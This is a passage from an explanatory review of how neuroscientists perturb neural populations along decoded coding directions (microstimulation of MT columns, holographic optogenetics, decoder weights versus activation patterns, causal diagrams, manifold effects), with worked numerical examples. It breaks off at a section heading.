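# Perturbing neural populations along decoded directions: when behavior follows and when it does not

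## Coding directions and the tools that push activity along them

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. The rate at which a neuron fires often varies with something in the world, such as the direction in which an object moves, or with something the animal is about to do. Researchers can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and a simple statistical procedure can often recover from these recordings which stimulus an animal saw or which choice it is about to make. This shows that the information is present in the activity, but not whether the animal's behavior depends on it. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation of visual cortex, Cicmil and Krug (2015) note that some neurons might merely reflect information that later stages of processing do not use.

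The direct way to test whether neural activity affects behavior is to change the activity artificially and measure whether behavior changes too. Neuroscientists have done this with electric current in monkeys and light in mice, and researchers who study language models now do something similar inside artificial networks.

### From a recording to a direction

Two neurons are enough to show the geometry of a coding direction. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) paired each motion-sensitive neuron it analyzed with an imaginary "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction of motion. Suppose one neuron in a pair prefers rightward motion and the other leftward. When dots on a screen drift clearly to the right, the rightward neuron fires 40 spikes per second and the leftward neuron 20; when the dots drift left, the rates swap.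 On a graph with one axis per neuron, rightward motion puts the pair at (40, 20) and leftward motion at (20, 40).

A population state is the activity of all recorded neurons at one moment, written as a vector with one entry per neuron. The coding direction is the direction along which activity differs between two stimuli or choices, usually calculated as the difference between the two mean population states. For example, if a rightward and a leftward neuron have mean activity (40, 20) in one condition and (20, 40) in the other, the coding direction is (20, −20). Moving activity along this direction raises the rightward neuron's activity and lowers the leftward neuron's. The same arithmetic applies to a thousand neurons, although a graph with a thousand axes can't be drawn.

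A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With weights (1, −1), the sum is +20 for rightward motion and −20 for leftward motion, so a threshold of zero separates them. Newsome and colleagues described the same rule as choosing the direction of whichever neuron fired more. Geometrically, the weighted sum projects the population state onto a line and discards everything at right angles to it (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*).

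In this example the decoder weights and the coding direction point the same way, but they need not. If the neurons' trial-to-trial fluctuations are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ for both stimuli, the best linear decoder has weights w = Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference of the means and Σ describes how the neurons fluctuate together. A neuron whose average rate is identical for both stimuli can then receive a large weight, because subtracting its activity cancels noise it shares with its neighbors. Pushing activity along the coding direction is therefore a different experiment from pushing it along the decoder weights.

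Neither vector has to match the readout, the combination of the neurons' activity that downstream circuits use to produce behavior. Jazayeri and Ostojic write that in higher brain areas, an experimenter may find a variable with a linear decoder, but there is no a priori reason to assume the brain uses one.

### The random-dot task and the psychometric shift

Most of the early experiments used one task, which also supplied the vocabulary for later ones. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) describes it in full. A monkey looks at a patch of flickering dots. Each dot appears for an instant, and 45 milliseconds later the computer either replots it a fixed distance away in the chosen direction, making it a signal dot, or puts a new dot at a random place. The percentage of signal dots is the motion's strength, which the 1992 paper calls correlation and later papers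 call coherence. It ranges from 0%, which is pure noise, to 100%, where the whole pattern moves in one direction. Near the limit of the monkey's ability, below about 10%, hardly any dot carries the signal more than twice in a row, so the monkey has to pool motion over the patch rather than follow one dot.

The monkey fixates a central point, watches the dots for two seconds and then looks at one of two lights, one for each possible direction. A correct answer earns a drink. The experimenters place the dots in the part of the visual field that the neurons under the electrode respond to, and set the motion to either the neurons' preferred direction or the opposite one, called the null direction. The neurons are in the middle temporal area (MT), a visual region where more than 90% of cells are selective for direction and cells with similar preferences sit together in columns.

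Newsome and colleagues defined threshold as the coherence that gives 82% correct answers. One MT neuron, compared with its antineuron, had a threshold of 4.4%, while the monkey's threshold on the same trials was 6.1%. A single cell therefore carried enough information to outperform the monkey, but this decoding result would be the same if the monkey made no use of that cell.

To measure what a stimulation does, experimenters plot the proportion of choices in the preferred direction against signed coherence, positive for motion in the preferred direction and negative for the null direction. The result is an S-shaped psychometric curve, and one can write it as

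P(preferred) = F[k(C + b + δS)]

where F rises smoothly from 0 to 1, C is the signed coherence, k sets the steepness, b is the animal's standing bias toward one answer, and S is 1 on trials with stimulation and 0 on the rest. The quantity δ is the psychometric shift, the distance by which stimulation moves the whole curve sideways. It has the units of the stimulus. If δ is 10, the monkey behaves on stimulated trials as if 10 percentage points of extra coherent motion had appeared on the screen.

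Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, fitted curves that could differ only by an offset in motion coherence. They found that current in MT was equivalent to 13.7% coherence in one monkey and 27.7% in another. Those averages cover only the 15 of 20 electrode sites where stimulation significantly increased choices of the neurons' preferred direction, so an average over every site would presumably be smaller.

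The two-neuron picture explains what a shift measures. Let s be the change in population state that one percentage point of coherence produces, p the perturbation vector (the change that the stimulation in fact produces), and r the readout. If behavior depends linearly on the state, then

δ = (r · p) / (r · s)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing. Say that each point of coherence adds 0.2 spikes per second to the rightward neuron and takes 0.2 from the leftward one, and that an electrode near the rightward neuron adds 10 spikes per second to it and, by spillover, 6 to the other. With a readout of (1, −1), the shift is 4 divided by 0.4, or 10 points of coherence. Had behavior depended on the rightward neuron alone, the same current would have been worth 50 points. A shift is thus evidence about the readout as well as about the strength of the push.

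Dividing the shift by the width of the curve makes results comparable across tasks that use different stimuli. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* reports a shift of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.64 for one monkey, on a scale where the strongest stimuli were at −1 and 1. The ratio is 0.66, so stimulation moved choices by about two thirds of a threshold.

Two other effects can mimic or hide a shift in the curve. Stimulation may add noise, which flattens the curve without moving it. An animal may also favor one response target whenever it senses something unusual. Varying the preferred direction from site to site guards against this bias, since a fixed habit would not change with the tuning of the neurons under the electrode.

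### Three ways to move the population state

How well a tool can test a coding direction depends on the angle between that direction and the perturbation vector. The cosine of the angle is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The push of (10, 6) in the example above has a cosine of only 0.24 with the coding direction, because most of it raises the activity of both neurons together.

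Microstimulation, the oldest of the tools, passes weak current pulses through an electrode tip to excite nearby neurons. Newsome and colleagues used 10 microamperes (µA) at 200 pulses per second for as long as the dots were visible. Cicmil and Krug list currents of 1 to 50 µA for most recent work in monkey visual cortex. The current acts largely on axons, the fibers that carry spikes away from a cell. It indiscriminately excites the axons of local cells and fibers of passage, which only run through the area.

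Researchers have disagreed about how far the excitation reaches. The older view, from work by Stoney and colleagues in 1968, was that current excites the cells in a ball of tissue around the electrode tip and that the ball grows as the current rises. Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009), in *Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons by electrical microstimulation*, instead found activated cells scattered sparsely over a wide area, and concluded that the current directly excites axons only in a volume tens of micrometers across. *Stoney vs Histed*, a computer simulation of a column of cortex, reconciles the two views. As current rises, the region where spikes start grows, while the volume containing the activated cell bodies stays about the same size and fills in more densely. Activity then spreads through connections between neurons. Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2018),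 in *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex*, imaged the cortex of anesthetized rats with a voltage-sensitive dye and found that single pulses and short trains evoked activity over a few millimeters.

Microstimulation can't select neurons by their preferences, so its precision depends on anatomy. In MT, the neighbors of a cell that prefers rightward motion mostly prefer rightward motion too, so stimulating them together changes activity with a large component along the coding direction. Cicmil and Krug review MT experiments that support this. Moving the electrode by roughly 100 µm abolished the bias in the monkeys' choices, and so did raising the current to 80 µA, which also made performance worse overall. Where neurons with opposite preferences are intermingled, anatomy doesn't provide this selectivity.

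Ordinary optogenetics uses light instead of electrical current. Researchers give neurons the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein that makes the cell fire or silences it, depending on the type of opsin, when light arrives. A genetic marker can restrict the opsin to one type of cell, and *Spatio-temporal activation patterns of neuronal population evoked by optostimulation* notes that the light drives mainly cell bodies at the site of the gene injection, which reduces the problem of stimulating passing fibers. However, wide-field light cannot single out neurons by what they respond to (Papaioannou and Medini, 2022, *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*). If the rightward and leftward neurons belong to the same cell type and sit side by side, the light adds about as much to one as to the other, and a push of (10, 10) has a cosine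 of zero with the coding direction. The method matches a chosen direction well only when the difference is between cell types or whole regions, for instance when the left and right halves of the brain favor opposite choices. According to *Probing neural codes with two-photon holographic optogenetics*, most optogenetic studies have used activation schemes with this low spatial resolution.

Holographic optogenetics targets individual cells using near-infrared laser light and opsins that respond when they absorb two photons at once. The probability of this absorption rises with the square of the light's intensity, so excitation stays close to the focus. A spatial light modulator, a liquid-crystal device that reshapes the laser's wavefront, splits the beam into many spots and directs each to a cell body. A second laser images the same tissue through a calcium indicator, a protein whose fluorescence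 rises when a neuron fires. The experimenter can therefore measure what each cell responds to, compute a coding direction, choose an ensemble (a set of neurons to stimulate together) and observe the outcome.

Hira and Isomura (2026) report in *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* that typical experiments stimulate about 10 to 50 cells at once, and that one group reached 631 cells in a second by switching between sets. In the sharper set-ups, excitation extends about 10 µm sideways, the width of a cell body, and about 20 µm in depth. Targeting is still imperfect. Hira and Isomura describe an experiment in which Yang and colleagues targeted about 50 cells in mouse visual cortex and activated 78% of them, but untargeted cells within about 20 µm also responded.

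Even when stimulation hits exactly the intended neurons, the change in activity doesn't fully align with the coding direction. Suppose the direction spans 1,000 neurons, with entries that follow a normal distribution around zero, and the light adds equal activity to only the 30 neurons with the largest positive entries. The cosine between the change in activity and the coding direction is then about 0.39. Stimulating all 500 or so neurons with positive entries raises it only to about 0.56, because the neurons whose activity should fall don't change. A random set of 30 would typically give a cosine within 0.03 or so of zero, so careful selection still improves alignment a great deal. Inhibitory opsins can in principle lower the activity of the neurons with negative entries, and Hira and Isomura describe one system that has driven cells in both directions.

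Hira and Isomura report that, across many studies, exciting chosen cells produced a net suppression of other cells, both nearby and in distant regions, although functionally related cells sometimes became active together. The circuit's response therefore adds many entries to the perturbation vector that the experimenter did not choose. Imaging can reveal these changes, but the imaging laser may itself activate the opsin, it is difficult to get balanced amounts of opsin and indicator into the same neurons, and the usual imaging speeds reach only 30 to 60 frames per second, which is too slow to capture fine timing.

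### Decode, perturb, check, compare

*Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990) and *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992) established the form of the test. If the activity of direction-selective neurons underlies the perception of motion, then adding activity to neurons that prefer one direction should shift judgements toward that direction. Experimenters record the neurons' preferred direction before stimulating them, so they can predict the direction of the shift in advance.

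The modern experiment starts with a recording of the population during the task, from which researchers compute a coding direction or decoder weights. They choose a stimulation that should move the state along that vector and apply it on a random subset of trials, so that stimulated and unstimulated trials share the same motivation, fatigue and habits. The reward rule matters because monkeys can learn, over thousands of trials, to detect currents of around 10 µA in visual cortex, so an experiment that rewards detection may teach the animal to use activity it previously ignored. In the MT experiments, as Cicmil and Krug describe them, the monkey was rewarded for reporting the dots correctly whether or not current was applied, so it lost rewards when it followed the stimulation against the dots.

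The next step is to check how the stimulation changed neural activity. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* describes such a check with electrodes. In resting monkeys, the experimenters passed 15 µA through one contact of a 96-channel array for 120 milliseconds and recorded activity across the whole array before and after. Many behavioral experiments lack such a recording, so researchers infer the perturbation vector from the tuning of a few cells near the electrode tip.

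The most important comparison is with a control perturbation of equal strength that pushes activity in a different direction, such as stimulating the same number of randomly chosen cells or applying the same current a short distance away. Without this control, a change in behavior might result from extra activity in that patch of cortex, whatever its direction.

If a perturbation moves choices as predicted, its vector p overlaps the readout r. This does not show that the readout equals the coding direction, because any push with a positive r · p would shift choices the same way. Distinguishing overlap from equality requires several different pushes, ideally including some that the decoder predicts will have no effect.

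Stimulation may also leave choices unchanged. The direction may be behaviorally inert, meaning that it can be decoded but perturbing it does not change the measured behavior. Alternatively, the stimulation may have been too weak, or may not have moved the neural state along the intended direction. Distinguishing these explanations requires a record of the evoked activity, which may be one reason Cicmil and Krug find so few published negative results.

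Stimulation may also shift choices away from the neurons' preference. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* reports two sites in one monkey where this shift was significant. Weak stimulation does not easily explain these shifts. Either the current raised the activity of neurons other than those recorded, or the readout gives the recorded neurons the opposite sign to the one their tuning predicts.

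## Why a direction that can be decoded need not drive behavior

Suppose an animal's choice depends on one number, D = r · x, where x is the population state and r is the readout. Stimulation changes the state from x to x + p, so D changes by r · p. The decoder weights don't appear in r · p, so a researcher can decode the stimulus perfectly from x even when r · p is zero.

Treating D as a weighted sum is an assumption. Wohrer and Machens (2015) make it for percepts in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* and derive how the neurons' trial-to-trial fluctuations must then covary with behavior. If the true relation is curved, the formula still holds for small pushes, but r is then the slope of behavior with respect to each neuron's activity at the current state. That slope may differ between states, so the same push can change behavior in one state but not in another.

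In a brain–computer interface, recorded neural activity moves a cursor on a screen through a readout that is known exactly. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a matrix B converts ten numbers that summarize the population's activity into the two components of the cursor's velocity. Eight of the ten dimensions form the null space of B, so adding any pattern from them changes the activity but not the velocity. Activity in those eight dimensions could still carry information that a decoder would find, perhaps about how alert the animal is.

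In a natural task, nobody knows the readout weights r, and activity can vary along many more dimensions without changing the readout. If the readout is a single weighted sum over 1,000 neurons, 999 dimensions are perpendicular to r.

### Decoder weights and activation patterns

Noise that neurons share can make the decoder weights point away from the difference of the means. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show how the weights can then mislead. In their simplest example, one recording channel picks up the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat artifact, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are (1, −1), equally large for both channels even though the second contains no signal.

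Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call an input like the heartbeat channel a suppressor variable. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, a patient's age is also a suppressor variable, because a model may need it to correct for the normal baseline blood pressure.

The 2013 paper's name for decoder weights is an extraction filter, and it contrasts them with an activation pattern, the vector that shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress noise at the same time, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of these it is doing. Even its sign is unreliable. For one signal, the conversion from weights w to pattern a is

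a ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the recorded data. When the decoder is the optimal linear one for two stimuli, w = Σ⁻¹d, multiplying by the covariance undoes the inverse and returns d, the difference of the means. (Σₓ also includes the variance that the stimulus itself causes, but this only adds a further multiple of d.)

A decoder's weights and the corresponding activity pattern point in the same direction if the neurons fluctuate independently and with equal variance. Otherwise they generally don't, and Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real brain-imaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated. They give the example of a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove tissue unrelated to the function while missing the tissue that matters. An experimenter who uses decoder weights to choose which neurons to stimulate could make the same mistake,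 with milder consequences.

The activation pattern shows where the signal is present, but not whether anything downstream uses it. Researchers who steer language models face the same choice of vector. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what a network's representation encodes from what the network uses.

### A worked example

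In a two-neuron example, each neuron's activity fluctuates from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and the two neurons' fluctuations have a correlation of 0.8. Stimulus A raises the mean of neuron 1 by one unit relative to stimulus B and leaves neuron 2 unchanged, so the difference in means is d = (1, 0). The noise covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), each divided by 0.36. The decoder weights Σ⁻¹d are (2.78, −2.22), proportional to (1, −0.8).

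The standard measure of how well a signal separates two stimuli is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Neuron 1 alone has d′ = 1. With weights (1, −0.8), the means still differ by 1, but the variance of the weighted sum falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and d′ is about 1.67. The best possible accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. This improvement comes entirely from neuron 2, which doesn't respond to the stimulus. The conversion multiplies the weights by Σ and gives the pattern (0.36, 0), which correctly shows the signal in neuron 1 only.

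We now push the population by one unit of length, either along the weights, by adding (0.78, −0.62), or along the difference of means, by adding (1, 0). The table below gives r · p for five possible readouts. The percentages show how often the animal would choose A on trials where it would choose A half the time without stimulation, assuming the only noise in the decision comes from the two neurons.

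| Readout r | Push along the decoder weights | Push along the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8), the optimal decoder | +1.28 (98%) | +1 (95%) |
| (1, 0), neuron 1 alone | +0.78 (78%) | +1 (84%) |
| (1, 1), the plain sum | +0.16 (53%) | +1 (70%) |
| (1, 2), mostly neuron 2 | −0.47 (44%) | +1 (64%) |
| (0, 1), neuron 2 alone | −0.62 (27%) | 0 (50%) |

If downstream circuits simply add the two neurons' activity, a push along the best decoder's weights nearly cancels out, because it raises one neuron's activity and lowers the other's. Increasing the noise correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 improves the decoder, with d′ rising to 3.2, but a push of the same size then changes the sum by only 0.04 instead of 0.16.

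An animal with the readout (1, 2) performs the task poorly but above chance. Pushing its neural activity toward A along the decoder's weights makes it choose B more often, so an experimenter who expected more choices of A would see a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The difference of means, d, is the better vector for testing whether the animal uses the population at all. A change of stimulus moves D by r · d. If the animal tells the stimuli apart using a linear readout of this population, r · d can't be zero, and a push along d has to move its choices in the expected direction. This doesn't depend on these numbers. The decoder weights are useful for testing a narrower hypothesis, that the brain reads the population the way an optimal decoder would. If it does, a push along the weights should have 1.28 times the effect of a push along d. The ratio should be 0.78 if only neuron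 1 matters and 0.16 if the brain takes a plain sum.

### Signals with no path to behavior

The geometry above assumes that the recorded population affects behavior, which may not be true. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, by Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), represents the possible causal relationships as diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second.

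In the diagram X₂ ← X₁ → R, activity X₁ produces the response R and is also copied to X₂. If the copy is good, a decoder can predict R about as well from X₂ as from X₁. But perturbing X₂ does not change R, because no arrow leads from X₂ to R. A brain area that receives a signal about a decision made elsewhere would behave like this.

A hidden variable produces the same appearance. In X₁ ← H → R, some unrecorded state H, such as the animal's expectation about the next trial, affects both the recorded activity and the response. X₁ and R are then correlated, sometimes strongly, but pushing X₁ does not change R. Shared noise has a similar effect in the worked example. If the readout is neuron 1 alone and the stimulus is held constant, the mean activity before the two choices differs along (1, 0.8). Neuron 2 predicts the choice nearly as well as neuron 1 but contributes nothing to it. The same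 problem arises whenever researchers infer a readout from natural fluctuations using choice correlations or intersection information (the part of the stimulus information that also informs the choice).

Decoders can also miss real causes. In the chain X₂ → X₁ → R, X₂ affects the response R only through X₁, so a decoder that includes X₁ gains no information from X₂ and gives it no weight. Perturbing X₂ would still change the response. A low decoder weight therefore doesn't show that a neuron is irrelevant to behavior.

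Weichwald and colleagues turned these cases into rules. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a feature of the activity is relevant if it varies with the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from the activity, and a feature is relevant if removing it while keeping all the others makes the best possible prediction worse. The causal conclusions that can be drawn from relevance depend on whether the condition is a stimulus, which comes before the activity, or a response, which comes after it.

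| Relevant in encoding? | Relevant in decoding? | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause, possibly not |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect of the stimulus | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

Neuron 2 of the worked example belongs in the third row of the stimulus column because it provides context. Knowing its activity helps a decoder interpret neuron 1.

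The two columns differ because an experimenter can randomize a stimulus but not a response. Randomizing the stimulus rules out a hidden common cause of stimulus and activity, so a feature that varies with the stimulus must be an effect of it. Activity and response could still share a hidden common cause. The response column is the relevant one for finding what drives behavior, but its top row, where most interesting neurons fall, is inconclusive. Without further assumptions, no analysis of recordings alone can determine whether those neurons drive behavior.

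The rules assume faithfulness, the condition that no dependence disappears because two influences cancel exactly. Brains have many compensating pathways, so this assumption is not safe, and the rule that an unrelated feature "is not a cause" is weaker than it looks. The rules also assume that the diagrams contain no loops, although Weichwald and colleagues suggest handling feedback by treating the same variable at different times as different variables.

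Perturbing a signal that drives behavior can still have little effect if parallel pathways carry the same signal. If ten populations carry it and the decision averages them, pushing one has a tenth of the effect of pushing all ten. The other populations can also undo the push. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues in mice on premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movements. Silencing a large part of it in one hemisphere did not change the selectivity of activity before a movement. Silencing both hemispheres strongly disrupted that selectivity, even when the researchers accounted for the volume of tissue they had silenced. The intact hemisphere had been compensating for the silenced one.

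### Pushes that the circuit does not pass on

Shared inputs and connections between neurons limit a population to far fewer patterns of firing rates than it could in principle produce. Jazayeri and Afraz call the set of patterns observed during a task the intrinsic manifold. It is related to the task subspace, the few dimensions that hold most of the population's variance during the task, but it can be curved. An on-manifold perturbation moves the population to a pattern in that set, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it to a pattern outside it.

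This distinction matters because real circuits are nonlinear. Neurons fire no spikes when their input is below a threshold and no additional spikes when it is above a ceiling, and downstream cells have adapted to the patterns they normally receive. If the readout were strictly linear, the distinction would be irrelevant, because a push p would change the output by r · p wherever the activity ended up.

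Most pushes are off-manifold unless someone designs them otherwise. If a task occupies k of N dimensions, a random push of length 1 has a projection of about √(k/N) onto the task subspace, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 neurons. The rest of the push goes into patterns that the population doesn't produce during the task. Decoder weights also tend to point toward these patterns, because the optimal decoder favors directions with little noise. In the worked example, natural fluctuations along the weights have a standard deviation of 0.47, so a unit push in that direction moves the population more than two standard deviations from its usual position, compared with one standard deviation for the same push along the difference of means.

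Pushing neural activity off its manifold can still affect behavior. Electrical or optical stimulation of the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) produces patterns unlike those evoked by any image. People report an unfamiliar flash of light, called a phosphene, yet strong stimulation still makes monkeys look toward the corresponding location. Jazayeri and Afraz infer that not all of V1's normal patterns are necessary for orienting the eyes. They also cite an experiment by Hofer and colleagues that stimulated spots on the human retina close to the width of a single color-sensing cell. The participants saw a wide range of colors, including some they had never experienced.

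The importance of the manifold is open to dispute. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes the claim that a few dimensions conveniently summarize the data from the stronger claim that the circuit computes with them. He points out that the measured number of dimensions changes with the task, the brain state and even the time step used to bin the spikes, and that a simple task may use only a few of the dimensions the population can reach. A pattern that never appears in a recording of one simple task may still be part of the circuit's normal activity. Calling a perturbation off-manifold therefore explains a null result only to the extent that the recording sampled the animal's normal activity.

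The circuit's dynamics can also remove a push before it reaches behavior. Suppose that, left to itself, a small deviation from the population's usual course evolves according to a matrix A, so that after a time T the push p has become e^(AT)p. If the brain reads the population at that later time, the effect on D is

r · e^(AT)p

instead of r · p. Along a direction in which deviations decay with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, less than 1% of the push remains after half a second. Along a direction in which the circuit accumulates evidence, deviations persist, and an early push can count in full. Two equally decodable directions can therefore differ greatly in their effect on a choice, and recording the population during and after stimulation is the way to find out which kind a given push hit.

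Under the same formula, a push can have no effect now but have one later, because e^(AT) can rotate p into the readout. Motor cortex is the standard example. Its neurons change their activity while an animal waits for a signal to move, yet the muscles stay still. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* describes activity before a movement as confined to movement-null dimensions, where it builds up without driving the movement, and activity during the movement as occupying different dimensions. In the model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, the circuit needs precise control of its preparatory activity only in the directions that affect the coming movement, and can let it drift in the others. So a direction can have no immediate effect on the muscles and still shape a reach that begins 300 milliseconds later, and experimenters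 who look only for an immediate twitch would wrongly classify it as inert.

Silent preparation has other explanations. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* reviews the oldest, for rapid eye movements, in which a switch in the brainstem blocks the command until it is time to move, so r is zero until then. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, describes the standard account for arm movements, in which preparatory activity is a weaker, subthreshold version of the activity that drives the movement. He argues that the null-space account, proposed by Kaufman and colleagues, appears to contradict some earlier findings. Jazayeri and Ostojic caution that direct evidence is lacking that brains separate signals with perpendicular linear readouts.

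Stimulation during the waiting period could help to separate these accounts, since they predict different results. If preparation is subthreshold movement activity, a strong enough push along the preparatory coding direction should trigger the movement early. If preparatory activity lies in a null space, the same push should not move the muscles but may alter the later reach, while a push along the output dimensions should trigger a movement. If a downstream switch blocks output during the wait, neither push should trigger a movement.

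*Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* notes that spikes may encode information at a precision of about a millisecond that the animal doesn't use when coarser timing is enough. Stimulation that changes this fine timing but not the average firing rates may therefore have no effect on behavior.

### What a positive result and a null result support

Jazayeri and Afraz argue that causal knowledge comes from randomization, which means setting a variable's value independently of everything else. Whether neurons are recorded or stimulated does not by itself determine whether a finding is causal. If an experimenter plays sounds from random positions while recording an animal's auditory neurons, the effects of the sound on the neurons and on behavior are causal findings, but the relation between the neurons and behavior is a correlation. In a stimulation experiment, the randomized variable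 is whether the laser or current is on, so the experimenter learns what the stimulation causes, but the relations among the things it changes remain correlational.

This limits what a positive result can show. Jazayeri and Afraz consider a researcher who uses light to drive neurons in area A that project to area B, and finds that B's activity and the animal's behavior both change. The neurons in A influence behavior, but we still don't know whether they do so through B, because the light may have had other effects. Jazayeri and Afraz distinguish off-target effects, such as exciting passing fibers, from secondary effects, in which exciting one type of neuron raises the activity of a second type and only the second type matters to the behavior. Either way, the experimenter has learned r · p for a p other than the intended one.

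A change in behavior can also be too unspecific to interpret. Jazayeri and Afraz illustrate this with an old riddle about a radio. If removing a transistor adds noise to the sound, it doesn't follow that the transistor's function was to reduce noise. They look for selective control, where different perturbations change behavior in different and predictable ways. In their example, an experiment on rats by Znamenskiy and Zador, perturbing the auditory cortex as a whole only made the animals less sensitive to the sounds. But stimulating the cortical neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, biased the animals' choices in the direction predicted by the neurons' preferred frequencies.

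When control is selective, Jazayeri and Afraz recommend repeating the test on progressively fewer neurons until selective control fails. They define the neural code as the smallest set of features that still controls the behavior. They also argue that a successful off-manifold perturbation may be more informative than an on-manifold one, since it shows that the behavior doesn't require the patterns the perturbation violated.

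On-manifold pushes can reveal only part of the readout r. If all the activity in a task lies along one line, every on-manifold push lies along that line too and measures only the component of r in that direction. Two readouts that share this component but differ in every other direction will give identical results. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to push in directions that the population doesn't take by itself, and determining r within k dimensions takes at least k linearly independent pushes. Perturbations that imitate natural activity are therefore best for testing whether a signal matters, and unnatural ones are best for finding how the brain weights individual neurons.

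Null results are harder to interpret, and how informative they are depends heavily on whether the perturbation was on-manifold or off-manifold. When an on-manifold perturbation leaves behavior unchanged, Jazayeri and Afraz argue that either the signal is epiphenomenal, meaning it has no influence on the behavior, or the experimenter needs to perturb more neurons or different ones. They rate null results from off-manifold perturbations among the least informative, because the area may be irrelevant, the experimenter may have controlled too few dimensions, or the perturbation may have stimulated the right neurons in the wrong pattern.

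A statistical condition also applies to both. In the worked example, an animal that sums its two neurons would go from 50% to 53% choices of A after a push along the decoder weights. An experimenter would need about 3,600 trials with stimulation and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% significance level. A few hundred trials would probably give a null result even if the animal relied on the population completely. A null result is therefore most useful as an upper bound on r · p, for a p that the experimenter has measured. If the bound is well below the effect that the animal's own performance requires, the null result counts against the readout in question.

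A null result also applies only to the behavior the experimenters measured. Jazayeri and Afraz observe that many neural states can correspond to the same measured choice, because the population may also encode things the task doesn't measure, such as the animal's prior expectations. A perturbation that doesn't change left–right choices might still change reaction times or how long the animal will wait for its reward.

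## Electrical stimulation of tuned columns in monkeys

An electrode can push the activity of a population in the motion area MT roughly along a coding direction, even though it cannot select individual cells, because neurons in the same column prefer similar directions of motion. The columns run perpendicular to the cortical surface, and the preferred direction shifts in an orderly way from one column to the next, so the columns representing each point in the visual field cover all directions of motion.

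Electrical stimulation moves a motion readout much further when the activated neurons have similar preferred directions, as they do within a column. Suppose a neuron's weight in the readout for rightward versus leftward motion is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and rightward, which gives +1 for a cell that prefers rightward motion, 0 for upward and −1 for leftward. Let a current add one spike per second to each of 400 neurons. If all 400 prefer rightward motion, the readout moves by 400. If their preferences are spread evenly over a 45-degree range centered on rightward, it still moves by about 390. If their preferences vary at random around the circle, the contributions mostly cancel, and the readout typically moves by about 14 in an unpredictable direction.

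### Motion judgments in MT

To match the size of a column, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated only where the recorded cells kept the same preferred direction over at least 150 µm of electrode travel, and they chose a current that, according to earlier measurements, directly excites neurons within about 85 µm of the tip. They could check the tuning only along the electrode's path. Newsome and colleagues concede that in some experiments the current almost certainly reached columns other than the intended one.

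They stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys, and stimulation significantly shifted the psychometric curve at 30 of them (18 of 38 sites in one monkey, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third). At a 5% significance level, chance would produce about three such sites, split evenly between the two directions. Of the 30 significant shifts, 29 were toward the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred.

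Newsome and colleagues show two of these experiments in full. In one, the current shifted the monkey's choices as much as a change of 7.7 percentage points in coherence would have. In the other, the shift was equivalent to 20.1 points, and the monkey chose the preferred direction 118 more times on stimulated trials than on unstimulated ones. Both effects are large for a current of 10 µA, since they exceed the monkey's 6.1% threshold in the recording example.

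The current also seems to have acted locally. The preferred direction occasionally flipped to its opposite within 100 µm of electrode travel. In one such case, the experimenters stimulated at sites 250 µm apart, on either side of the flip, and biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. A general effect of the current, such as distraction or arousal, would not reverse over such a short distance.

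They also placed the dots outside the receptive field of the stimulated cells, the region of the visual field to which those cells respond. The bias then shrank greatly or disappeared. The current presumably excited the same neurons as before, so the readout differed. The monkey gave weight to those neurons only when the motion it had to judge fell in their receptive field.

Stimulation had no significant effect at the other 32 sites, although the cells there had clear direction tuning. At some of them, this may be because the electrode was near the edge of a column. Later work in the same area found another reason.

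### Which direction columns the monkeys used

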